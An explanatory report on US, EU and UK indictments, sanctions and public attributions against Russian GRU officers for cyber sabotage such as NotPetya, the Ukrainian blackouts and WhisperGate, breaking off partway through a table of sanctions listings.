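# Indictments, sanctions and public attribution as responses to GRU sabotage

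## The GRU, its destructive attacks and the three kinds of response

The GRU is Russia's military intelligence service, part of the General Staff of the armed forces. Over the past decade its officers have cut power in Ukrainian cities, wiped computers at an Olympic Games and released a program that shut down hospitals and shipping terminals on several continents. Since 2018 Western governments have responded mainly by charging GRU officers with crimes, sanctioning them and naming them publicly. Officials and researchers disagree about whether these measures do any good. Their disagreement also bears on the newer question of what the same governments could do if Russia sabotaged a company that develops artificial intelligence.

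### The service and its units

The GRU's official name has been the Main Directorate, or GU, since 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Military Intelligence*, but the old initials are still widely used. Its two Russian rivals, the civilian foreign intelligence service (SVR) and the domestic security service (FSB), also spy and hack abroad. Besides collecting military intelligence, the GRU commands special forces brigades, manages mercenaries and runs "extensive cyber, sabotage, and assassination operations", the analyst Andrew Bowen writes in *Russia's Foreign Intelligence Services* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress. He links most of the bombings, arson and cable-cutting in Europe since 2022 to the GRU, and a smaller share to the FSB.

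Russian agencies other than the GRU also attack infrastructure. Britain and EU states blamed a unit of the FSB for a failed attack on Poland's power grid that could have left 500,000 people without electricity in winter, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*.

Three GRU units matter most here, and the fullest official description of them is the UK government's *Profile* (2025).

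Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm, specialises in destructive attacks, which erase data or stop systems working rather than copy information. Its usual targets are essential infrastructure and the control systems that run it. In December 2015 it disabled part of Ukraine's electricity grid, cutting power to 230,000 people for one to six hours.

Unit 26165, which researchers call APT28 or Fancy Bear, is best known for espionage and for leaking what it steals, including the US Democratic Party's documents in 2016. France also blames it for the 2015 sabotage of the broadcaster TV5 Monde. In April 2018 four men working for the unit travelled to The Hague to hack the international chemical weapons watchdog from nearby, which is called a close-access operation.

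Unit 29155 carries out physical sabotage and assassinations. British officials link it to the 2014 explosions at a Czech ammunition warehouse and to the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, and his daughter in Salisbury in 2018. The unit later added a cyber wing, made up mostly of young recruits under experienced handlers, which the British call "ill-disciplined and haphazard". Shortly before the 2022 invasion, this wing attacked more than 70 Ukrainian government systems with a data-destroying program.

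### NotPetya

The attack that set the pattern for the Western response began on 27 June 2017, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six officers of Unit 74455 gives the most detailed official account of the attack, though no court has tested its allegations.

NotPetya got into computers through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used to send tax information to their government. Prosecutors allege that the officers obtained the program's code and tampered with its update files three times, in April, May and June. The April version collected the official registration numbers of the companies tied to each computer, and in some cases the officers looked up the numbers to see which organisations had installed the file, so they had at least some means of knowing whom they were about to hit. For a little over three hours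 on 27 June, they rerouted traffic meant for the M.E.Doc update server to their own server in France, and computers requesting a routine update received NotPetya.

Once on a machine, the program stole login details and used them to reach other computers on the same network. Where that failed, it used EternalBlue and EternalRomance, two tools that exploit flaws in Windows. The US National Security Agency had built both, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked them. *Summary* (Fry and Rebo, 2020) points out that prosecutors left out of the indictment where the tools came from. Microsoft had issued a patch for EternalBlue in March, but the program could still enter a patched computer using passwords collected from an unpatched one.

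NotPetya then encrypted the files it found and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. The demand disguised the attack as ransomware, but nobody held a key that could restore the files, so paying could not recover them.

Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp (2023), who documented the case for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, explain that firms with no use for Ukrainian tax software caught the program through private links to infected networks. It did not travel over the open internet. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, caught it through such a link at 7:23 a.m. local time, little more than two hours after the first deliveries in Ukraine, and lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, was also hit.

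The usual figure for the total damage is $10 billion, but its origin is hard to trace. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp attribute an estimate of more than $10 billion to the White House and cite a US Treasury release from March 2018. But that release refers only to "billions of dollars in damage", and the White House statement from the month before uses the same phrase. Neither document gives a total or explains how the damage was estimated.

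Attempts to reproduce the number by adding up individual losses account for only part of it. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative in 2026, could trace about $4.9 billion to particular victims. Some of that is shaky. He puts FedEx's loss at $1 billion, while US prosecutors put it at $400 million, and he counts $560 million for Ukraine. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces the Ukrainian figure to a finance minister's "boldest assumption" of 0.5% of GDP.

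*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a paper by economists at the US Federal Reserve, found eight listed companies whose reported costs from NotPetya total about $1.8 billion. It estimated that these companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion because their suppliers had stopped working. The combined total of about $9 billion excludes losses in Ukraine and Russia and losses at unlisted organisations. So $10 billion is a reasonable order of magnitude if it includes customers' losses. The public evidence supports perhaps half that amount for the infected organisations alone.

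The other common figure, nearly $1 billion, is more reliable but covers only three victims, all named or described in the US charges. Heritage Valley spent more than $2 million on response and recovery, FedEx spent about $400 million after the attack on its subsidiary TNT Express, and a large American drug maker, almost certainly Merck, spent more than $500 million.

The White House also called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", though the claim about cost is doubtful. One tally, published on the political science blog The Loop, puts the cost of two computer worms from 2003 and 2004 at more than $65 billion each. NotPetya is the reference case because it drew every kind of response that Western governments have since used against the GRU. The White House blamed the Russian military nearly eight months after the attack, the Treasury cited the attack when it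 imposed sanctions a month later, and a grand jury approved criminal charges in October 2020, more than three years after the attack.

### Attribution, listing and indictment

A public attribution is an official public statement that a named state, service or person carried out an attack. The government making it decides how certain it must be and how much evidence to publish. The White House statement on NotPetya was four sentences long and contained no evidence. An attribution also does not have to include a legal judgement. Many governments condemned NotPetya, but Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp found that only Estonia and, later, the European Union mentioned international law when they did so. An attribution does not change the legal position of a person it names, but it ends their anonymity, which is a real loss for an intelligence officer.

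A sanctions listing is an official decision that a person or body meets the criteria of a sanctions law, for instance by having carried out, directed or supported an attack. It freezes any assets within the jurisdiction, forbids people there to deal with the target and often bars the target from entry. Ministers or officials make the decision, and they need less proof than a criminal conviction requires. They can also draw on secret material. The Treasury described the further sanctions it was planning in March 2018 as "informed by our intelligence community". A listing can cover a commander who took no part in the hacking, or an entire organisation, as when Britain listed all three GRU units in July 2025. Its effect depends on whether the target has money, property or plans abroad.

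An indictment is a formal criminal charge approved by a US grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecutors' evidence without a defence present. The jurors must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. That is well short of proof of guilt, and the US Department of Justice's press release *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* includes the standard reminder that the charges are "merely accusations". An indictment is still the most demanding of the three measures, because prosecutors have to tie a named individual to particular acts, such as writing one component of NotPetya, and be ready for a trial. John C. Demers, who announced the charges as assistant attorney general, thanked investigators in his *Remarks* (2020) for evidence that could hold the six men "accountable in a court of law".

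An indicted officer risks arrest in any country willing to extradite him to the United States, where the most serious of the 2020 counts carries a maximum of 27 years in prison. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so in practice an officer who stays there is limited in where he can travel for as long as the charge stands.

The three kinds of response overlap. Nearly every sanctions listing or indictment of a GRU officer is also an attribution, since it sets out who did what and for which service, and governments often announce several measures on the same day.

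### What the measures are for

Officials tend to state several purposes at once. The British government wrote when introducing its *Profile* that by exposing the GRU it is sending the message that "we know what Russia is doing, it will not be tolerated", and that those responsible will answer for it. At least six separate aims lie behind statements like this.

The most ambitious aim is deterrence, which means persuading Russia's leaders that another attack will do them more harm than good. This was the White House's aim when it promised "international consequences" for NotPetya. A smaller aim is to discourage individuals from working for the GRU. According to the British government, Unit 29155's cyber division worked with a company called Impuls to recruit hackers from Russian universities. Being put on a sanctions list may matter a great deal to a student who hopes to travel or work for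 a foreign firm, even if it has no effect on the General Staff.

Disruption means directly taking away the servers, malware, money or staff that an attacker needs to act. An indictment does none of this by itself, though other action can accompany it. In the 2020 case, for example, some technology companies disabled many accounts on their own initiative. Governments may also want to publish how an attack worked so that defenders can recognise the next one.

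Victims may also want an official answer about who harmed them. Scott Brady, the US attorney in Pittsburgh, spoke in 2020 of an obligation "to seek justice on behalf of these victims". But official attribution can complicate victims' insurance claims. The insurers of Merck and the food company Mondelēz refused to pay for damage from NotPetya because their policies excluded "warlike action" by a government, and several governments were then blaming the Russian government for the attack. Merck won in court in 2021 and Mondelēz settled the following year.

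The last aim is to set norms by marking certain conduct as unacceptable, even when no one can punish it. Demers gave this as one reason for charging state hackers, saying that such cases "reinforce norms of responsible nation state behavior in cyberspace".

A measure can fail at one aim and succeed at another. The 2020 indictment came too late to help anyone defend against NotPetya, since security companies had analysed the program long before. Nor did it stop Unit 74455, which Ukraine's security service blames for the December 2023 attack on Kyivstar, a telephone company with 24 million customers. But the indictment did give a Pennsylvania hospital group an official account, down to the minute, of what had happened to it and who had allegedly done it. Whether indictments work depends on the aim, and much of the argument about these measures comes from people who have different aims in mind.

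That argument has three main positions. Defenders of the measures say they usefully penalize officers by depriving them of anonymity, travel and money, and demand little of the governments that use them. Critics say the measures have failed, because the GRU has kept attacking and the people named remain out of reach in Russia. Others want governments to rely mainly on disrupting the attackers' operations and putting wider pressure on the Russian state, with indictments, sanctions and public attribution in a supporting role.

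## The US criminal cases against GRU officers

Between July 2018 and September 2024, US grand juries charged 26 GRU officers and one civilian hacker in four cases. Four of the officers were charged in two cases each. In a fifth case, made public in September 2026, prosecutors accuse five people working for Russian intelligence of plotting murder and sabotage, but the case's link to the GRU is much weaker. None of the five cases has come to trial, so no court has tested the accusations.

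| Made public | Federal court | Defendants | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | District of Columbia | 12 officers of Units 26165 and 74455 | 11 counts: hacking conspiracies, identity theft, money laundering |
| October 2018 | Western Pennsylvania | 7 officers, at least 5 of them from Unit 26165 | Conspiracies to hack, defraud and launder money; wire fraud; identity theft |
| October 2020 | Western Pennsylvania | 6 officers of Unit 74455 | 7 counts: two conspiracies, wire fraud, damage to computers, identity theft |
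| September 2024 | Maryland | 5 officers of Unit 29155 and 1 civilian | Conspiracies to hack and to commit wire fraud |
| September 2026 | Southern New York | 5 people, none described as a GRU officer | Conspiracies to finance terrorism and to commit murder for hire |

### How prosecutors build a case

GRU officers in Moscow allegedly used false names to get many of their servers, web addresses and email accounts from companies in the United States and elsewhere. A court can order an American company to give the FBI its records of when someone opened an account and where they logged in from. Victims can supply the infected machines and the logs of what happened on them.

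FBI offices in Atlanta, Oklahoma City and Pittsburgh worked on the 2020 case for more than two years. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) acknowledges help from Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter, numerous victims, British intelligence and the authorities of Ukraine, Georgia, South Korea and New Zealand.

Intelligence agencies may know who carried out an attack long before prosecutors can say so in court. In *The Russian Cyber Indictments* (2020), James Lewis, a technology specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes that the Justice Department wants evidence that would secure a conviction if the suspect ever stood trial. Investigators have to find information they can confirm, and officials have to remove classified material before the case goes to a grand jury. This took more than three years for NotPetya,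 about six months for the officers whom the Dutch caught in The Hague in April 2018, and only weeks for the murder plot of summer 2026.

A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members, who meet in secret, and at least 12 must vote for the charges. The court can then seal the indictment, or keep it secret, so that a suspect who does not know about the charge may travel to a country that will arrest him. Once prosecutors unseal the indictment, they lose that surprise but can publicise the case. The court in Pittsburgh kept the 2020 indictment sealed for four days. The 2024 indictment of Unit 29155's officers stayed secret for about four weeks, from 7 August to 5 September, according to The Independent. It was a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one and can add defendants or charges.

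The court issues an arrest warrant for each defendant at the prosecutors' request. US federal courts cannot begin a trial without the defendant present, so the case stays open until someone arrests him or prosecutors drop it.

The State Department can also offer rewards for information on defendants through its Rewards for Justice programme. In April 2022, the programme offered up to $10 million for information on the six officers charged in 2020. When prosecutors unsealed the 2024 case, it offered up to $10 million for information on any defendant's location or hacking, according to the Maryland prosecutors' version of the US Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged*. The Moscow Times' *US charges 5 Russian military officers over Ukraine cyberattacks* (2024) gives a combined figure of $60 million, which appears to be that maximum multiplied by the six defendants.

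### Why the indictments contain so much detail

The Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure require an indictment to contain only a "plain, concise, and definite" statement of the essential facts, but the 2020 indictment runs to 50 pages. Lawyers call such a document a speaking indictment because it describes the crime in detail as well as stating the charge.

Much of the US Department of Justice's account has little to do with securing a conviction. The department gives the street address of Unit 74455's headquarters in Khimki, outside Moscow, and says that people in the GRU call the building "the Tower". It attaches photographs of the six officers. It also takes two pages to explain how a program called KillDisk could draw a mask from the television series *Mr. Robot* on a victim's screen, computing the image on the spot from a grid of numbers.

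Since the defendants will probably never appear in court, the indictment may be the only chance to lay out the case in public. Lewis sees it as a message to other governments that the United States can work out who was responsible for an attack. He adds that prosecutors prepare such cases carefully because they expect scrutiny from abroad. An indictment can also serve a diplomatic purpose. Two weeks before the 2020 charges, Russia had offered the United States a "reset" in cyberspace relations. Demers, backed by a detailed indictment, used his announcement of the charges to call the offer "dishonest rhetoric".

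Even a long indictment sets out allegations, not the evidence for them. Prosecutors choose what to include and seldom explain how they know it. They can allege that an officer sent a particular email on a particular afternoon without disclosing whether the information came from an email provider, a seized server or a spy.

### The 2018 cases: espionage and leaks

Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the 2016 US election, brought the first case on 13 July 2018. Its twelve defendants include Viktor Netyksho, the commander of Unit 26165. Officers of his unit began in 2016 by spearphishing volunteers and employees of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, according to a Justice Department announcement in court records published by Justia. Spearphishing means sending emails tailored to trick a particular person into giving up a password or opening a harmful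 file.

The officers then allegedly released stolen documents in stages, using two invented identities, DCLeaks and Guccifer 2.0. They also passed documents to an organisation that prosecutors do not name, almost certainly WikiLeaks. The releases continued into November 2016.

The US Department of Justice's *Netyksho et al indictment* (2018) contains eleven counts. The first charges eleven of the men with a hacking conspiracy, eight concern identity theft, and one concerns money laundering. The remaining count charges two officers with a separate conspiracy to hack people and bodies that administered the election. One of the two, Anatoliy Kovalev of Unit 74455, is named again in the 2020 case.

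The second case followed in Pittsburgh in October 2018. Three of its seven defendants already faced the July charges. The US Department of Justice places five of the seven in Unit 26165 and describes the other two only as Russian military intelligence officers. Their main targets were the sports bodies that had exposed Russia's state doping programme or supported a ban on its athletes. They allegedly stole records on nearly 250 athletes from about 30 countries and published some of the records under the name "Fancy Bears' Hack Team", sometimes after altering them. Unit 74455 worked with Unit 26165 by maintaining the accounts that spread the material.

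If hacking from Russia failed, or the stolen passwords did not give enough access, a team travelled to the target with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov allegedly did this in Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics and in Lausanne that September. In April 2018 they went to The Hague to target the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which was investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal. They intended to go next to a Swiss laboratory that had analysed the poison.

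The conspirators also targeted Westinghouse, a nuclear company based near Pittsburgh that supplied fuel to Ukraine. In December 2014 they registered a web address that matched the company's own except for a "q" in place of a "g", and emailed at least five employees a link to a fake login page. After collecting a working password, the page sent the employee to the real Westinghouse site, so nothing seemed wrong.

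Both 2018 cases are mostly about espionage and leaks. The October charges cite the law against damaging computers, but prosecutors say the officers typically broke in to steal information. Neither case covers NotPetya, which had happened more than a year earlier.

### The 2020 case: sabotage

The October 2020 indictment was the first against GRU officers to centre on sabotage. The US Department of Justice says the purpose of the conspiracy was "to deploy destructive malware and take other disruptive actions" for Russia's benefit. The indictment covers attacks over four years, including NotPetya.

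The earliest attack charged is the Ukrainian blackout of December 2015. In spring 2015, the hackers sent malicious email attachments to technical staff at three electricity distributors, stole passwords with a program called BlackEnergy and used them to enter the networks that control substations. After cutting the power, they ran KillDisk to delete logs and make the computers unusable. In the next attack, a year later, they used Industroyer, a more specialised program that could operate a substation's switches and circuit breakers. It cut power to Kyiv for about an hour.

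Also in December 2016, the conspirators wiped computers at Ukraine's finance ministry and treasury while officials were preparing year-end pension payments. About 150,000 electronic transactions failed.

Prosecutors are more cautious about the French part of the case than its reputation suggests. They allege that there were seven spearphishing campaigns in April and May 2017 against more than 100 people, including members of Emmanuel Macron's party, and that a GRU-controlled social media account offered party documents to people in France. But they attribute the leak that followed, just before the presidential vote, to "unidentified individuals".

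The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea is described at the greatest length. The International Olympic Committee had barred the Russian team from competing under its flag because of Russia's doping programme. The conspirators allegedly broke into the Games' main technology contractor and collected login details from more than 16,000 of its computers and servers. At 7:42 p.m. on 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony, they released a program that wiped machines across the contractor's network. They had written it to resemble the work of the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team, after studying samples of its programs.

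Two months later, officers posing as journalists wrote to the OPCW and a British defence laboratory about the Skripal poisoning. The OPCW told them to send their information to three official British addresses instead, and the conspirators sent spearphishing emails to those as well. The last attack in the indictment, in October 2019, defaced about 15,000 websites in Georgia, many with a picture of a former president captioned "I'll be back".

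The indictment charges most of this conduct only through two conspiracy counts, which cover all the attacks. Two wire fraud counts concern transmissions of NotPetya, a minute apart, to the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley, and the single count of damaging computers concerns the same hospitals. Two identity theft counts concern passwords belonging to employees of the Olympic contractor. The blackouts in Ukraine, the most dangerous acts in the indictment, are charged only as part of the conspiracies.

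Geography probably explains much of this. Prosecutors normally have to bring a federal charge in a district where some part of the crime took place, so a local victim allows a local grand jury to examine a worldwide campaign. The 2020 indictment specifies that all of Heritage Valley's internet traffic passed through servers in western Pennsylvania, and the October 2018 indictment makes the same point about Westinghouse.

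The penalties are just as odd, since damaging the hospital's computers carries up to ten years in prison and wire fraud carries up to twenty. Wire fraud requires deception, and prosecutors argue that a hacker who logs in with someone else's password is misrepresenting who he is. The officers also allegedly registered web addresses under false names, which adds seven years to each maximum.

### From an act to a named officer

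Count Five concerns the damage to Heritage Valley. Under the federal computer crime law, prosecutors must show that someone knowingly transmitted a program or command and thereby intentionally damaged a protected computer, which includes almost any computer connected to the internet. To reach the ten-year maximum, they must also show at least one of the serious results listed in the count, which are losses of at least $5,000 within a year, harm to patients' care, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more computers.

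NotPetya encrypted hard drives across two hospitals, 60 doctors' offices and 18 other sites. Staff could not open patients' histories or laboratory results, and they had to repeat tests before operations. Recovery cost far more than the $5,000 loss threshold. The hospitals' own records could prove most of this.

Linking the damage to particular people is harder. Prosecutors allege that Yuriy Andrienko, Petr Pliskin and Pavel Frolov began studying the Ukrainian tax program and its company registration numbers in about April 2017. They allege that Frolov helped write the part of NotPetya that used leaked tools to enter other computers when its usual methods failed, and that Sergey Detistov helped write the parts that restarted infected machines and deleted their logs. They also allege that Andrienko and Pliskin celebrated with others after NotPetya's release.

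The indictment attributes none of these acts to the other two defendants, Kovalev and Artem Ochichenko, whom it describes elsewhere mainly as senders of spearphishing emails. The case against them on Count Five is therefore noticeably weaker, but they still face it. Prosecutors charge all six defendants with aiding and abetting, and US law also lets a jury convict a member of a conspiracy for foreseeable crimes that his partners commit to further it.

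The FBI has not disclosed how it knows who wrote which part. Some allegations appear to rest on ordinary records, such as searches on a website or the registration of a domain. Others suggest that investigators had a much closer view of the conspirators' activity. For example, prosecutors describe the conspirators logging into a server they managed in Moscow to look for news of the Olympic attack. To prove at trial that two officers celebrated NotPetya, the government would need something like a message, a recording or a witness.

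A defence lawyer could also contest intent, arguing that the officers were attacking Ukraine and did not want to harm an American hospital, which was infected through another organisation. Prosecutors, however, allege that the officers designed NotPetya to spread to connected networks. Demers called its worldwide spread "entirely foreseeable", but the officers could have foreseen the damage without intending it.

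### The 2024 case: WhisperGate

Maryland prosecutors charged a civilian, 22-year-old Amin Stigal, in June 2024. In September they unsealed a superseding indictment that added five officers of Unit 29155. CyberScoop's *U.S. charges five Russian military members for destructive cyber ops* (2024) identifies the most senior as Yuriy Denisov, a colonel who commanded the unit's cyber operations. *Maryland Grand Jury Charges GRU Members, Civilian in Ukraine Hack* (Manes, 2024) lists the others as Vladislav Borovkov, Denis Denisenko, Dmitriy Goloshubov and Nikolay Korchagin.

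The main allegation is that the unit attacked Ukrainian government systems in January 2022, shortly before the invasion. It allegedly used WhisperGate, a program that, like NotPetya, was disguised as ransomware and that demanded $10,000 in bitcoin, according to IELR Blog's *Maryland Federal Grand Jury Indicts Amin Timovich Stigal* (2024). William DelBagno, the FBI agent in charge in Baltimore, said the attack "could be considered the first shot of the war".

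Most of the damage was in Ukraine, so the connection to a Maryland court is less obvious than Heritage Valley's was to Pittsburgh. Prosecutors rely partly on the program's route. According to The Baltimore Banner, the hackers distributed it through the systems of an unwitting US company. They also allegedly probed the computers of a federal agency in Maryland between August 2021 and February 2022. IELR Blog counts 63 probes and notes that the court papers do not disclose whether any succeeded.

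In the US Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged* (2024), officials say that the defendants targeted 26 NATO countries as well as Ukraine and one American agency. Yet the only charges are conspiracy to break into computers and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Unlike in 2020, there is no separate count for damage to a computer, perhaps because prosecutors had no American victim comparable to Heritage Valley, which had wiped machines and a bill for the repairs.

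### The 2026 case: murder plots and arson

A Manhattan grand jury approved the most recent indictment on 9 September 2026, and prosecutors unsealed it six days later. It alleges that what prosecutors call the "RIS Network" (RIS stands for Russian Intelligence Services) has organised attacks and killings abroad since at least 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2026) identifies Kirill Khrameev as an FSB officer and his father Yuri as a former colonel in an unspecified Russian intelligence service. The other defendants are two Cubans, Oemis Romagoza Durruthy and Yaidel Delgado Suarez, and a Venezuelan, Angel Eduardo Castro, all living in Russia.

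The indictment mentions the GRU only as background. In a list of earlier Russian operations, prosecutors note that a German investigation reportedly linked the service to a drone attack at Leipzig/Halle Airport. They do not describe any of the five defendants as a GRU officer. intelNews' *US indicts members of Russian spy cell for plotting assassinations* (2026) carries the label "GRU Unit 29155", but the indictment's descriptions of the defendants do not support it. The case is included here because it involves the same kind of sabotage that European governments attribute to the GRU, and because prosecutors charged it under a different law.

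The American plot dates from July and August 2026. Suarez and Castro allegedly used an encrypted messaging app to hire a Venezuelan living in Brooklyn, who photographed and filmed addresses linked to a prominent Russian dissident. They then offered him $40,000 to kill the dissident. When he refused, Suarez asked whether he knew "someone who wants to do construction", which prosecutors say was code for murder, according to NPR's *DOJ charges Russian agents with plotting attacks, including in US* (2026). Meduza's *U.S. uncovers network that plotted assassinations of Russian 'dissidents'* (2026) quotes the investigative journalist Christo Grozev, who called it the first fully documented attempt by Russian intelligence to carry out an assassination on US soil.

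A year earlier, the Khrameevs had allegedly approached an American living in Lithuania about a Kremlin critic near Vilnius. They paid him $200 for surveillance and offered about $25,000 for a killing, which he declined. Yuri Khrameev then proposed setting fire to a warehouse or an electrical substation, which he called a "simpler job". He wrote that he was interested in every country that was helping Ukraine.

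Durruthy's alleged role was logistics. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $1,000 in cryptocurrency to an associate and booking hotels for him in the Czech Republic and Poland, in connection with attacks that included one in Prague. Meduza reports that journalists at Deutsche Welle, the German public broadcaster, separately found that he had organised arson attacks in four EU countries. Some of the people he recruited did not understand what they were taking part in.

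All five defendants are charged with conspiring to finance terrorism, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Yuri Khrameev, Suarez and Castro are also charged with conspiring to commit murder for hire, which carries a maximum of ten years. All five remain at large, according to the US Department of Justice's *Members of Russian Intelligence Services Network Charged with Conspiring to Finance Terrorism* (2026).

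The financing law, set out in GovInfo's *Prohibitions against the financing of terrorism*, applies to anyone who wilfully provides or collects funds, intending or knowing that the money will be used for certain violent acts. It applies even if no attack takes place. On a conspiracy charge, prosecutors who can prove an agreement to finance an attack do not have to prove that money changed hands for a particular one. For Count Five of the NotPetya indictment, by contrast, they would have to prove that a program reached a hospital's computers and damaged them.

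Hacking conspiracies are also crimes, as the 2024 case shows, so prosecutors do not always need a completed cyberattack either. But the evidence is likely to differ. A hacking case may depend on code, server logs and the ownership of online accounts, while much of the published evidence in the New York case consists of chat messages, small payments and hotel bookings. Messages that a recruit has kept can be as useful to investigators as malware analysis.

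The financing law is also narrower because it covers only certain kinds of attack. The act must either be an offence under one of several listed treaties, which deal with crimes such as bombings and hijackings, or be intended to kill or seriously injure civilians or other people taking no part in hostilities. In the second case, it must also aim to intimidate a population or compel a government or international organisation to do something. Burning an empty warehouse would not meet the second test, so prosecutors would have to show that it was an offence under one of the treaties. A program that only erased a company's data would be hard to fit under either test.

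## Sanctions by the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Officials can impose sanctions without a grand jury or a local victim like the Pennsylvania hospitals in the NotPetya case. Between them, the United States, the EU and Britain have sanctioned the GRU, its three best-known units and more than 30 of its officers.

### What a listing does and who must obey it

A sanctions listing forbids other people to deal with the listed person. A bank that holds his money must freeze it, so he still owns it but cannot withdraw or move it without an official licence. EU citizens and companies may not provide him with money or "economic resources", according to *Russian hybrid threats*, an announcement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). "Economic resources" covers anything he could turn into money, goods or services, so renting him a server can also be illegal. He also may not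 enter the EU or pass through it.

An American listing freezes property and bars dealings in much the same way, as PolicyRisk's *Treasury Freezes Russian Cyber Villain's Assets* (2026) explains. A British listing can also disqualify a person from being a company director.

Sanctions bind the citizens and companies of the country that imposes them, wherever they are, and anyone doing business in its territory. British sanctions also apply in the overseas territories, several of which are offshore financial centres. Three days after Britain listed 13 people and one company in July 2026, the TCI Financial Services Commission's *Financial Sanction Notice 52 of 2026* (2026) published their names and applied the same measures in the Turks and Caicos Islands. People and companies in Russia that fall outside these groups do not have to comply, so a Moscow bank can keep paying a listed colonel's salary.

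Western firms therefore do most of the daily work. They have to check customers and suppliers against each list, since a person absent from the American list may be on the British or European one. ComplexDiscovery's *UK and EU coordinate first simultaneous cyber sanctions*, an article for compliance specialists, points out that British authorities can fine a firm for a breach without proving that it knew or had reason to suspect one, though a criminal case requires more. The risk is greatest for companies that pay ransoms, because the hacker they pay may be listed under a real name they don't know.

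The United States can also use secondary sanctions to put pressure on foreigners who have no American connection. A foreign bank that knowingly handles a large transaction for certain listed Russians risks losing its access to the American financial system. The entry for Igor Kostyukov in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, the US Treasury's online database, includes this warning. In July 2026 the entry still listed him as first deputy chief of the GRU, although he has headed the service for years.

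### The American system

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the American sanctions list. Its powers over hackers come mainly from a 1977 law and an executive order issued under it. The law allows the president to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and block the property of those behind it. President Obama did this for cyberattacks in April 2015 with Executive Order 13694, which covers attacks from abroad that pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy, for instance by disrupting critical infrastructure. In December 2016 he widened the order to include election interference and used it against the GRU.

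The other source is the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA), which Congress passed in 2017, largely because it distrusted how the new president would handle Russia. Section 224 requires the president to sanction anyone who knowingly undermines cybersecurity in a significant way on behalf of the Russian government, but the executive branch decides who meets that description and when to announce it.

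The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can list a person without a court's approval by assembling a file and publishing the name. The listing has no expiry date of its own. A listed person can petition OFAC for removal or sue, but American judges defer heavily to the government on national security and can read any secret part of the file without showing it to the person.

OFAC still uses both its cyber-related sanctions programme and CAATSA against Russian hackers outside the GRU. In February 2026, OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) added Oleg Kucherov, a man from Samara, to the sanctions list under both programmes.

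### The European system

In May 2019, the EU created a cyber sanctions regime that names no country. It did so with two linked acts. Decision 2019/797 obliges member states to enforce the travel bans, and Regulation 2019/796 makes the asset freezes directly binding on people and companies.

The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, can list anyone who is responsible for a cyberattack, supports it or is associated with the attackers. The attack must have had a "significant effect" and been an "external threat" to the EU or its members. An attack is external if, for example, it comes from outside the EU or its perpetrators operate from there. Ministers judge significance by factors such as the scale of the disruption, the number of people and countries affected, the economic loss and the kind of data stolen. An attempted attack also counts if it could have had a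 significant effect. The Council can also list people for attacks on countries outside the EU, which has allowed it to cite operations against Ukraine.

A member state or the High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, proposes a name for the sanctions list. Romania's foreign minister said in July 2026 that her country had just proposed listings for the first time, according to Kyiv Independent's *EU, UK impose first-ever joint sanctions against Russian cyber-war complex* (2026). Every member government must then agree, so any one of them can block a listing. The final stage can be quick: a draft of one July 2026 listing, Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643 concerning restrictive measures* (2026), is marked for restricted circulation and dated six days before ministers approved it. The measures take effect on the day they are published, which gives the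 target little time to move money.

The Council must publish its reasons for each listing, and a listed person can challenge them before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. In the *Kadi* case of 2013, the EU's highest court held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons rests on a sufficiently solid factual basis, so a suspicion shared among intelligence services is not enough. The General Court can examine secret material under special rules, but only if a government is willing to hand it over. Many are unwilling, so officials tend to build their files from sources they can disclose.

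EU listings also lapse unless ministers renew them. Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027* reports that the current listings run until 18 May 2027 and their legal framework until 18 May 2028. Member states must therefore agree unanimously every year, and a single government could take the whole GRU off the cyber list by refusing to renew.

### The British system

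Britain took part in the first EU listings but needed its own law once EU law stopped applying to it. Its Cyber Sanctions Regulations took effect at the end of 2020, and Britain kept sanctions on the two GRU units the EU had already listed.

Britain's foreign secretary alone decides whom to sanction, and must have reasonable grounds to suspect that the person has been involved in cyber activity that undermines, or is intended to undermine, the security, prosperity or integrity of the United Kingdom or another country. A listed person can ask the foreign secretary to reconsider and then go to the High Court, where judges review whether the decision was lawful and rational and give ministers wide latitude on foreign policy.

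Of the three systems, the British one has the fewest obstacles between an intelligence assessment and a published name.

### The listings from 2016 to 2025

| Date | Listed by | GRU targets | Conduct cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | US | The GRU and four senior officers | Interference in the 2016 election |
| 15 March 2018 | US | The GRU again and six senior officers, including Kostyukov | The 2016 election, NotPetya |
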